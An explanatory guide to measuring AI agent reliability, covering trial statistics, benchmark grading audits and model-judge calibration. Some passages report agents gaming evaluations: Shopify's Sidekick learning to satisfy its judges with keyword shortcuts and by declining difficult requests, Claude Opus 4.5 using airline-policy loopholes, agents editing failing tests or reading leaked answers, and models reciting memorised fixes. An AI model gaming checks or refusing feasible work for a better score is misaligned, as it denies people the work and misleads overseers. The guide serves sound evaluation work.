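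The formula can also understate uncertainty on small suites. If an agent passes 20 tasks out of 20, the standard error is zero, as if the agent could never fail. *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that the usual error bars are inadequate below a few hundred data points. For the same result, the Wilson interval, which *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses to test agents, gives a more sensible range of 84% to 100%.

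New tasks usually improve precision more than repeated trials do, but a good task may take days to write, and a team needs at least five trials per task to estimate pass^5. Repeats are also better when the team only wants to know whether an agent has got worse on a fixed regression suite. Variance between tasks then doesn't add to the error, so the team can make the error as small as it likes by running more trials. More trials can't correct for a suite that doesn't resemble the agent's real work.

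### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

Suppose the old version of an agent passes 800 of 1,000 tasks and the new version passes 770, with one trial per task. If the two versions had worked on different tasks, the difference of 3 percentage points would have a standard error of 1.8 points, and chance could easily explain it.

If both versions worked on the same tasks, the team can compare them task by task. Say both versions pass 730 tasks and both fail 160, while the old version alone passes 70 and the new version alone passes 40. The comparison depends on the 110 tasks where the results differ, because the other 890 don't help to separate the versions. Analyzing the same scores this way reduces the standard error of the difference to about 1.0 point, which puts the drop nearly three standard errors from zero.

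Pairing helps more when the same tasks are hard for both versions. If their scores have equal variance, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance of the difference. Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, but the formula in the same paper gives one half. Scores from two versions of one agent tend to correlate more strongly than scores from two unrelated agents, so pairing should help most in regression testing.

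Comparing results task by task also shows changes that an average hides. On the 104 banking tasks in Li and colleagues' suite, the extra training raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 47.9% to 62.4%, but the rate fell on 28 of the tasks. Some of those falls are noise, since each task had only 20 trials per version. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies paired tests to repeated runs to identify the tasks on which an agent has really become more or less consistent.

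### How many trials a comparison needs

Small differences take a surprising number of trials. Suppose a team wants to detect a fall from 80% to 77%. It accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance (the test's *power*) of noticing the fall if it is real. With independent trials, each version needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 2,900

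The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The difference is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of trials. Pairing reduces the number needed. If the versions disagree on 11% of tasks, as in the example above, about 950 tasks are enough.

With 100 tasks and one trial per version, an unpaired comparison can reliably detect only a fall of about 18 points or more, so the 20 to 50 tasks that Anthropic suggests for a first suite soon become too few. Such a test would probably miss a 3-point fall in a mature product.

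Bjarnason and colleagues do a similar calculation for whole runs of SWE-bench Verified. With their median standard deviation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 runs (18,000 trials). These figures cover only the noise between runs on the same 500 tasks, so they don't show whether an improvement would carry over to other tasks.

### False alarms and early stopping

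A team that runs many suites on every change will see false regressions. If each of 20 suites independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Engineers who investigate a false alarm after most changes will soon start ignoring real regressions.

The Python library *evalci* (2026) offers two standard corrections for multiple comparisons. Holm's method sorts the results by p-value. With 20 comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 5% ÷ 20, the next below 5% ÷ 19, and so on until one fails. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of alarms that are false. Both work only if the team includes every comparison it made.

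Stricter thresholds also miss more real regressions. A practical compromise is to rerun any suite that raises an alarm and judge it on the new trials alone. The chance of two false alarms in a row is 0.25% for a single suite and about 5% for at least one of 20 suites. However, if each run has an 80% chance of catching a real regression, the chance that both runs catch it is only 64%.

Checking the results too often also raises the risk of a false alarm. If a team checks after every batch and stops as soon as the difference looks significant, five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level carry a false alarm risk of about 14%. *CELEUS* (2026) uses intervals that stay valid no matter when the team decides to stop.

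Teams want to stop early because full tests are expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that 100 trials in each of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000 per check, at $5 to $15 a trial. *Sequential testing* makes early stopping legitimate by setting the rules in advance. The classic version is Wald's sequential probability ratio test. Suppose long experience shows that the old version succeeds 90% of the time, and the team wants to catch a fall to 80%. A running total starts at zero and changes after each trial of the new version:

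- a success adds ln(0.80 ÷ 0.90) = −0.118
- a failure adds ln(0.20 ÷ 0.10) = +0.693

The result is a regression if the total reaches +2.89, and the new version is cleared if the total drops to −2.25. Between these limits, the result is inconclusive and the team runs another trial. The limits are set for a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the fall in success rate. Five failures in a row are enough for a regression result, and 20 successes in a row are enough to clear the version. On average, the test needs about 54 trials at either success rate, while a fixed-size test needs about 100. In Bhardwaj's experiments with five models, sequential testing used 78% fewer trials. Savings that large are plausible when an agent's success rate is far from the borderline.

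*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) stresses that this method requires the tasks to come in random order and the model to stay the same during the test. If the easy tasks come first, the test will clear a bad version before reaching the hard ones. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) adds that the stopping point varies from run to run, which makes results harder to reproduce, and that someone has to decide beforehand how large a drop is acceptable. Stopping early is also less useful with a large fleet. With 250 sandboxes, all 100 trials can run at once, so stopping early saves money but little time. Running the trials in batches of 20 and checking after each batch is a reasonable compromise.

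Teams can also save by running part of the suite and estimating the rest from past results. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) tests how well such estimates match the full score and ranking. It doesn't measure how many regressions the estimates miss or how many false alarms they cause, which a team needs to know when deciding on a release.

### Consistency, robustness and other measures of reliability

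Even a precise estimate of pass^k measures only repeated runs of one task under the same conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by researchers at Princeton University, proposes twelve measures in four groups, borrowing from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The table gives one formula from each group.

| Group | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether outcomes, actions and costs stay the same over repeated trials | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the task's success rate |
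| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with tool faults, changed data formats and reworded requests | Success rate with the change ÷ success rate without it, at most 1 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | 1 − average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm that does | 1 − probability of a violation × average severity |

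The consistency formula gives 1 if an agent always passes or always fails a task, and 0 if it passes half the time. Four passes in five trials give (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. An agent that fails every trial scores 1, so the score means little without the success rate. The formula also overestimates consistency when there are few trials. With the five trials per task that the researchers used, an agent that passes at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0.

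Researchers tested 15 models on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA suite and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, after excluding 24 with errors. Success rates rose considerably over two years of model releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. When the researchers made tools fail or changed data formats, most agents handled it well. They had more trouble with reworded requests. For example, an agent might handle "cancel my subscription" but fail on "end my plan".

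The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, now have successors, and the researchers used one agent harness per suite. But Li and colleagues' results with Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 also show a wide gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time. *Beyond pass@1* reports from 23,392 trials that reliability falls more than proportionally as tasks become longer and more complex. Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard has stopped adding new models while its team focuses on measuring reliability.

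An agent can repeat the same sequence of tool calls and still produce different results. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, repeated identical requests and compared the tool calls. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents scored 0.87 for choosing the same tools in the same order, but 0.69 for giving those tools the same arguments. For a refund agent, the arguments include the order number and the amount, so the agent can make the same sequence of calls in two trials but refund different orders.

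The Princeton researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have a good average. They treat any decline in safety as a separate reason not to deploy.

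## Errors in tests written as code

Repeating trials makes a score more precise, but it doesn't help when the grader returns the same wrong result every time. A grader makes a *false rejection* when it fails correct work and a *false acceptance* when it passes incorrect work. Code graders make both kinds of error, and audits in 2026 found many of them in widely quoted suites.

### What code graders check

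For programming tasks, the usual grader is a set of unit tests, short programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with the expected one. SWE-bench has two sets for each task. The first fails on the original code and passes once the agent has fixed the bug. The second passes on the original code and should still pass after the fix, so it catches agents that break something else. An agent must pass both sets and can't see the tests beforehand.

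Other graders inspect the results of the agent's actions. According to Anthropic, OSWorld's scripts examine files, application settings, database contents and on-screen elements. WebArena checks the web page's URL and content. For tasks that change data, such as placing an order, it also checks the site's database, because a confirmation page doesn't prove that the order exists.

Whoever writes a database check has to decide how much of the database to compare. τ-bench compares all of it, so it correctly fails an agent that returns Mei Davis's bottle but also changes her address. But if the shop stored a written reason for each return, two good agents would word it differently, and a full comparison would fail at least one of them. Checking only the order's status and the refund would pass both, but it would also pass the agent that changed her address.

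### Outcomes and steps

Checking the outcome is usually sounder than prescribing the steps, because most tasks have few acceptable end states and many acceptable ways to reach them. In one of Anthropic's sample tests, an agent must fix a flaw that lets people log in with an empty password. The graders try an empty password, but they also require a call to a tool named `edit_file`, so an agent that made the same repair with a shell command would fail. Anthropic offers the sample only to illustrate every type of grader.

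Some steps do matter, such as the identity check before a refund, and the grader has to look for them in the transcript. A grader that only searches for a call to the identity tool will pass an agent that issues the refund before the check or after the check has failed. The grader must verify that a successful check of this customer came before the refund.

Anthropic also recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts. An agent that verifies the customer and identifies the problem but fails to issue the refund is closer to working than one that fails immediately. Partial credit helps developers see where an agent gets stuck, but a team shouldn't count it toward the success rate, since the customer still has no refund.

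### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove unfair tasks from the original SWE-bench. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026, progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slowdown.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) audited the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too strict about how the agent wrote its fix. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description didn't mention. Another 5.1%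 had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 hard tasks, so it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. The other 362 tasks probably contain few tests that reject correct work, because o3 passed them consistently, but they could still contain tests that accept incorrect work.

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has overly strict tests. The task is to make pylint's diagram generator read type hints, the notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The test file imports `get_annotation`, a helper function the original developer wrote, but the task description doesn't mention that name. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails with an import error before any test runs.

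One task from the mathematics library SymPy has an underspecified prompt. The prompt describes only one bug, in which a function that finds the roots of equations in modular arithmetic sometimes misses the root 0. The original developer fixed this bug and two other issues, including a lack of support for composite moduli, and the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the missing root correctly but failed the tests for the other issues, which the prompt did not mention.

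*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that when an agent's work lacks something, the reviewer check whether the prompt asked for it or only the tests did. The reference solution can also be wrong. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) lists wrong logic and mishandled data among the errors in reference solutions, and a grader built on a wrong answer will fail agents that get the task right.

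### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer suite with longer tasks. In July 2026, it published an audit of that suite too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew the recommendation.

An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts by models, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Two separate reviews then examined the flagged tasks. In one, AI agents with access to each repository ran tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the suite). In the other, five engineers judged each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

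Besides strict tests and underspecified prompts, OpenAI found tests that were too weak and prompts that were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of a misleading prompt from the OpenLibrary project, where the task description called for one space but the hidden test expected two.

A later clean-up, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), changed even more tasks. In it, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing faults that an automated audit had flagged. The project repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together two thirds of the suite. It also hardened weak tests and fixed faulty environments, and many of those tasks had probably given most agents the right grade, so the share of tasks changed is not an estimate of the share of old verdicts that were wrong.

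### How scores reached 80.3%

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only about 512 are sound. The agent that scored 80.3% passed 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 75 broken ones.

One reason is that "broken" includes tests that are too weak, which raise scores instead of lowering them. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the suite, or about 69 tasks. The agent-assisted review found 4.1%, or about 30 tasks. Weak tests could therefore explain most of the 75 passes by the engineers' estimate, but fewer than half by the review's.

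Agents can also pass a strict test by making the same choice as the original developer. An agent that follows a project's conventions will often choose the same names and messages as the people who work on it, so a match isn't always luck. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, identified tasks in SWE-bench Verified with overly strict tests and found that the 30 best submissions still passed 31% of those tasks on average.

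According to The Decoder, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied the original solutions from the projects' histories.

### Memorised solutions

An agent may also know the answer before the trial starts because its model saw the task or its solution during training, a problem called *contamination*. SWE-bench is especially exposed because its tasks come from popular open-source projects, and many companies train their models on that code.

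For its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the solution, and for the worst cases a judge model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the task description. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and complete fix from the task's ID alone.

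Remembering material from training helps a model most when a test is unfair. One Django task requires a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 noted in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, and included it in its solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Newer models pass over 90% of the suite, or at least 450 tasks. About 418 tasks are not on OpenAI's list of faulty ones, so these models must pass at least about 32 that are.

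The effects of strict tests and memorised answers on scores therefore partly cancel out. A model that had never seen Django's code could fix bugs just as well and still score lower. But OpenAI's evidence doesn't show how large this effect is. A model that can recite a fix under repeated questioning might not have relied on it during the test, and some of the 32 passes could come from sensible guesses. On SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

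To limit contamination, OpenAI recommends putting published tasks behind a password, having experts write private tasks, and honouring *canary strings*, unique markers that identify files to leave out of training data. A company testing its own agent has an advantage if its tasks come from a codebase or support queue that it has never published.

### CORE-Bench from 42% to 95%

Grading errors can be hard to separate from other changes. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench Hard, a suite in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, rose from 42% to 95% with no change to the model, according to the official leaderboard (*CORE-Bench Hard*). Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran the model with a different agent harness and found mistakes in the grading, and the Princeton team behind the suite confirmed the results.

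| Agent harness | Grading | Score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | Automatic | 42.2% | 19 of 45 |
| Claude Code | Automatic | 77.8% | 35 of 45 |
| Claude Code | Corrected by hand | 95.5% | 42 of 44 |

Changing the agent harness added 35.6 points and correcting the grading added 17.7, so the harness accounts for about two thirds of the increase. This split depends on the order of the changes. The team published no corrected score for the CORE-Agent run, and some of its 26 failures may have been correct too. Each score comes from a single run.

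The team's account, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, explains the grading errors. The team had reproduced each paper three times by hand and accepted any answer within the range those runs predicted. When all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, so the grader rejected answers that differed only by a tiny rounding error. Anthropic cites an agent that answered 96.12 when the grader expected 96.124991…. Other tasks allowed more than one reasonable interpretation.

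These faults affected eight tasks, and the team marked the agent's answer to each as correct. The total number of passes rose by only seven, so the automatic grader had presumably already passed one of the eight. The team also removed a ninth task because the paper's dataset was no longer online.

When the team built the suite, the best agents scored about 20%, so few got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form. Stronger agents often gave such answers. The leaderboard shows a corrected score only for this one run, so comparing its 95.5% with the next entry's 62.2% exaggerates the lead.

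### Failing an agent that follows the instructions

Some graders contradict the task's instructions. Anthropic mentions an example in tasks from METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI agents. The instructions were to improve a result until it reached a stated score, but the grader required a higher score. If the target was 90, an agent that stopped at 90 as instructed would fail, while one that continued to 91 would pass. Claude lost marks for following the instructions, and models that were worse at following them scored higher.

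In a broader clean-up of its suite, METR (2026) removed 15 tasks and changed the definitions of 40, mainly because of confusing descriptions, tasks that were easy to cheat on and scoring errors. METR doesn't give a separate count for the threshold error. Most of its estimates of model capability stayed within their earlier margins of error, which were wide.

The τ²-bench flight change is harder to judge. Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded a basic economy ticket so that the customer could move his flight. Anthropic defended this solution at the model's launch, but acknowledged in the system card, a longer technical document, that the policy appeared to be meant to prevent such changes. The system card also describes a second loophole, in which the model cancelled the booking and made a new one.

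If the airline wanted to prevent every change, failing the agent was correct, even though the customer was better off. The error is in the written policy, which allows changes that the answer key counts as failures. When Anthropic stated explicitly that the policy ruled out changing a flight by any route, the model stopped using the loopholes.

Anthropic also corrected the airline tasks and sent its changes to the authors of the suite:

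| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |

The corrections fixed several faults, so the loopholes explain only part of the increase. Anthropic was also grading its own models. But Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were level on the original tasks and 10 points apart on the corrected ones, which shows how a faulty grader can hide a difference between models.

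### Tests that accept wrong work

False acceptances get less attention because nobody complains about a pass. *Veritas* (2026) describes an audit that ran deliberately wrong answers through the official graders of several suites and found the graders too lenient more often than too strict. In τ²-bench, 57 of 146 tasks had a gap in grading. In 33 of these, the grader failed an agent that did nothing but accepted a wrong answer that was close to correct. In the other 24, an agent that did nothing passed the database comparison. This can easily happen when the agent should refuse, because the correct final database is then the same as the starting one. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, 6 of 66 tasks accepted a corrupted output.

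An audit like this finds wrong answers that could pass, but real agents may seldom give them. Actual submissions are better evidence. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, a project that wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected about 20% of the fixes that the original tests had accepted from the 30 best submissions, and all 30 submissions changed rank.

Even a correct test checks only part of what makes work usable. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, on real software issues. The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. When people reviewed some of its code changes, none were ready to merge without more work.

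### Correcting a score for grader errors

If a team knows how often its grader is wrong, it can estimate the true success rate. Let p be the share of trials in which the agent really succeeds, FR the false-rejection rate (the share of correct work that the grader fails) and FA the false-acceptance rate (the share of incorrect work that it passes). The grader passes 1 − FR of the successful trials and FA of the unsuccessful ones:

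observed rate = p(1 − FR) + (1 − p)FA

Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 10% of successes (FR) and wrongly passes 5% of failures (FA). If an agent succeeds in 60 of 100 trials, the grader will on average pass 54 of the successes and 2 of the 40 failures, for an observed rate of 56%. If another agent succeeds in 90 trials, the grader will on average pass 81 of the successes and 0.5 of the 10 failures, for an observed rate of 81.5%. The observed gap between the agents is 25.5 points, while the true gap is 30. A perfect agent would score 90% on average, and one that always fails would score 5%.

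Solving the equation for p gives the correction:

p = (observed rate − FA) ÷ (1 − FR − FA)

For the second agent, this gives (0.815 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85 = 0.90. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The corrected rate depends heavily on FR and FA, which are hard to measure precisely. Suppose people review 50 correct trials and find that the grader rejected five. The estimate of FR is 10%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 21%. For an observed rate of 81.5%, the corrected rate could then be anywhere from 84% to an impossible 104%.

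Published audits often report a different quantity from FR, which is the share of correct work that the grader rejects. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) checked failures on five suites and found that 10.7% were correct work that the grader had rejected and another 4.7% came from broken tasks. Both figures are shares of the failures. If an agent passes 70 of 100 trials and about 3 of its 30 failures were really correct, the grader rejected 3 of 73 correct trials, so FR is only about 4%.

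These audit figures allow a simpler correction that doesn't need FR or FA. Human reviewers check a random sample of passes and another of failures, and the team adjusts the totals. In this example, the agent's true rate is 73%, minus the passes that the reviewers overturn. The team has to repeat the check for each agent.

### When the errors cluster in particular tasks

The formula assumes that FR and FA are the same for every agent. This assumption is false if the errors are concentrated in certain tasks, because the rates then depend on which tasks an agent can solve.

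A suite might have 80 easy tasks with good tests and 20 hard tasks whose tests reject every correct answer. An old agent solves only the easy tasks, so its score of 80% is right and its FR is zero. A new agent solves all 100 tasks but also scores 80%, so its FR is 20%. If the team applies the old agent's FR to the new agent, the corrected scores show no improvement. If it applies the new agent's FR to the old agent, the old agent's corrected score is 100%.

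Clustered errors also affect repeated trials differently from random ones. If a grader randomly rejects 10% of correct work, a perfect agent's pass^5, the chance that it passes a task five times in a row, is 59%. If the grader instead rejects everything on 10% of the tasks, the agent's pass^5 is 90%, and running more trials will not reveal the error.

Aggarwal and Hu gave two models from different companies each task's description and tests, and flagged a task if both models classified its tests as able to reject a reasonable fix. On tasks already known to have sound or overly strict tests, this method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of those with sound ones. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-Bench Pro. On Verified, it flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best submissions had solved, but only 5% of those that nearly all had solved. Those submissions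 passed 88% of the unflagged tasks and 31% of the flagged ones.

Flagged tasks might have low pass rates because they are harder, not because their tests are unfair. To check, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tests and then regraded 2,186 fixes that had failed the original versions. 61% of these fixes passed the loosened tests. Counting those that passed would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each of the top 30 submissions, or up to 12 percentage points.

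That is probably too generous, because loosening a test can also let wrong fixes through. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the fixes that had failed then passed. The difference between 61% and 29% is still good evidence that many of the rejected fixes were correct.

When errors are this concentrated, repairing the tasks is better than correcting the average. A team can start with the tasks that every strong agent fails, check them by hand, and regrade the saved work without running the agents again. Every repaired test should still reject known wrong answers. Deleting the bad tasks is quicker but usually makes the suite easier, because hard tasks are the most likely to be bad. A team that deletes tasks should recalculate old scores on the remaining tasks before comparing them with new scores.

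### Keeping graders and answers out of reach

These calculations all assume that the agent can't influence the grader. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reported in April that researchers had reached perfect or near-perfect scores on six well-known agent benchmarks without solving any tasks.

A pass is evidence of ability only if the agent had to do the work to get it. An agent that can read the answer may pass just by finding the file, and a pass is meaningless if the agent can change the tests or the recorded score. This can happen without any intent to cheat. A coding agent explores nearby folders as part of the job, and it may edit a failing test because it believes the test is out of date. More capable agents search more thoroughly, so leaked answers can give an advantage to the models that a team most wants to compare.

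The answers, hidden tests and grading code should stay outside the sandbox while the agent works, and the agent's credentials shouldn't give access to the stored scores. When the agent has stopped, the harness can copy only the agent's finished work into a fresh sandbox and grade it there, as Amazon does. If the agent changed any test files, the harness restores the originals before grading.

Some tests have to run on the machine the agent used. In Terminal-Bench, for example, the agent's work may be the state of the whole machine. The harness can still wait until the agent has stopped before copying the tests in. Reading transcripts catches some of the remaining leaks.

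Hiding the tests also makes a complete task description more important. In the OpenLibrary task, an agent that could read the test would have seen that it required two spaces. With the test hidden, an agent has only the incorrect instruction to go by.

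## Model judges and the review of transcripts

Code can check that the shop refunded Mei Davis $54.04, but a person or a model judge has to check whether the agent clearly explained why she had to choose between a return and an exchange. Anthropic advises using code graders where possible, and model judges where code can't do the job or is too rigid.

### Building a judge

A judge needs enough evidence to check the agent's claims. For the refund task, that means the whole conversation, the shop's policy, every tool call with its result and, if possible, the final state of the order.

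Giving a judge more material doesn't always help, though. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 judges on transcripts of web-browsing agents. When a judge based on the small model GPT-4o mini saw a screenshot of the final page, 64.5% of the trials it passed were real successes. Adding a text outline of the page lowered this to 62.1%. With neither, the figure was 60.7%, so this judge apparently relied mostly on the agent's steps.

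The next part is the rubric, the written criteria for a verdict. Anthropic recommends a separate judge for each quality instead of one that scores everything. For the refund, one judge could decide whether the agent explained the choice, and another could check whether its statements about the policy match the text its tools returned. A specific criterion, such as "The agent gave both amounts and said she could have only one", is easier to apply consistently than a vague one, such as "the explanation was clear".

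Anthropic also suggests letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, so that it doesn't invent a reason for a verdict. The team should count these answers separately and have a person review the transcripts, since counting them as failures would lower the agent's score because of information missing from the transcript.

A rubric can also leave out what matters most. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its judge scored only intent, brand voice and personalisation, but many of the real problems were of other kinds, such as losing track of the cart or mishandling a customer's confirmation. In 220 test conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes describing such problems and filed 113 of them under "brand voice".

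None of those notes stopped a release, because the company's automatic check never used the judge's scores. The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. In one batch of 100 conversations it reported no failures, while reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detected such problems, and they blame the rubric and how the company set up the check.

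Finally, the team keeps the judge's model, prompt and settings fixed. A judge that runs on a provider's servers can still become unavailable. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) used four judges to grade 8,750 code changes, but an outage stopped one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, after 7,653. Li left that judge out of the main analysis. Replacing it partway through would have meant that different judges graded different trials.

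### Calibrating a judge against people

Calibration means comparing a judge's verdicts with human ones and revising the judge until they match well enough. Suppose a team has 200 transcripts of refund conversations. Experts independently label each one against the rubric, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The team then splits the transcripts in two and holds one half out while revising the judge. All trials of the same task go into the same half, because a judge tuned on one trial of a task will probably do unusually well on the others.

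The team runs the judge on the first half and reads every transcript on which the judge and the expert disagree. Sometimes the judge has missed a tool result, sometimes the rubric is vague, and sometimes the expert made a mistake. The team revises the prompt or the rubric and runs the judge again. When the verdicts stop improving, the team runs the judge once on the second half and reports that result. Agreement on the first half overstates how well the judge will do on new transcripts, because the team adjusted the prompt to fit the first half. If the team revises the judge again after seeing the second result, it needs newly labeled transcripts for the next test.

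If the agent passes 95% of its trials, a random sample of 100 transcripts will include only about five failures, which is too few to measure how often the judge passes bad work. The team can deliberately label more failures, as long as it calculates the judge's error rates for good and bad work separately.

Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* says that 30 labels from a specialist are far better than 300 from people who don't know the field. Thirty labels are enough to expose a bad rubric but too few to measure a judge precisely. If the judge agrees with the expert on 27 of 30 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for its agreement rate runs from 74% to 97%.

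### Why 90% agreement can mean nothing

Suppose experts pass 90 of 100 trials and fail 10, and the judge passes all 100. The judge agrees with the experts on 90% of the trials but misses all 10 failures.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two graders would reach by chance, given how often each of them passes a trial:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

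Here the experts pass 90% of trials and the judge passes 100%, so the chance that both pass a trial is 0.90 × 1.00 = 0.90, and the chance that both fail it is 0.10 × 0 = 0. Chance agreement is the sum of the two, 0.90, so κ = (0.90 − 0.90) ÷ (1 − 0.90) = 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Something similar happens with real data. In one comparison in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a suite for agents that work with images and tools, people passed 90 of 100 items. The automatic verdicts passed 73 of those 90 and 6 of the other 10. They agreed with people on 77% of items, while passing every item would have given 90% agreement, and kappa works out at 0.14. In another comparison from the same work, people passed 44 of 100 transcripts. The judge passed 32 of those 44 and 2 of the other 56, for 86% agreement and a kappa of about 0.71. This judge is useful,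 but its verdicts would give a success rate of 34% instead of 44%.

Kappa also depends on the share of trials that succeed, which makes kappas from different suites hard to compare. A judge that wrongly fails 10% of good work and wrongly passes 10% of bad work has a kappa of 0.80 if half the trials are good, but 0.59 if 90% are good. A team should therefore report the false-rejection and false-acceptance rates as well, which it needs anyway to correct a score for grader errors.

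### How Shopify calibrated its judges

Shopify makes software for online shops. Its assistant, Sidekick, answers merchants' questions and does jobs such as filling in product forms. Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems*, based on a 2025 talk, describes how the company replaced hand-picked test examples with a sample of real conversations. At least three product experts labelled each conversation on several criteria, and Shopify measured how well their labels agreed.

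Shopify's first judges agreed with the human labels barely more often than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.02. Repeated changes to the prompts raised this to 0.61, compared with 0.69 between the experts. Shopify then randomly replaced the judge with a person in each conversation's group of graders. If it was hard to tell which groups included the judge, the company considered the judge trustworthy.

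Shopify also used the judges to train the model behind Sidekick, and the model learned to get good scores without doing the work. When asked for a list of customers whose status was "enabled", it searched for customers tagged with the word "enabled" instead of using the account-status field. It also learned to respond to difficult requests by explaining why it couldn't help. After Shopify revised the judges to recognise these behaviours, their average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.66 to 0.75.

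The improvement from 0.02 to 0.61 is too large to dismiss, but Shopify doesn't say how many conversations it used or whether it measured the 0.61 on held-out conversations. The replacement test also needs a large sample, because with only a few conversations even a poor judge could be hard to tell from a person.

### How often judges are wrong about agents

Lù and colleagues had experts label 1,302 transcripts from four models on five web suites. The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, found 83% of the successful trials, but about 30% of the trials it passed were failures. The suites' own code graders found only 56% of the successful trials, but 84% of the trials they passed were successes.

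Judges did far worse at spotting *side effects*, such as an agent buying products nobody asked for. When the GPT-4o mini judge reported a side effect, it was right at most 7% of the time. These models are old, and newer judges have done better on narrower questions. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra read 245 transcripts and judged whether the agent had noticed a mistake left over from earlier steps. It had to quote its evidence, and it agreed with people 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. It also agreed with them on 90.5% of 4,390 rubric items.

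It can also help to give judges notes on what a correct answer to each task should contain. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), judges with such notes reached kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 even though they used the older GPT-4.1. The study counted cases that the human raters found ambiguous as agreement with the judge, so these figures are somewhat too high.

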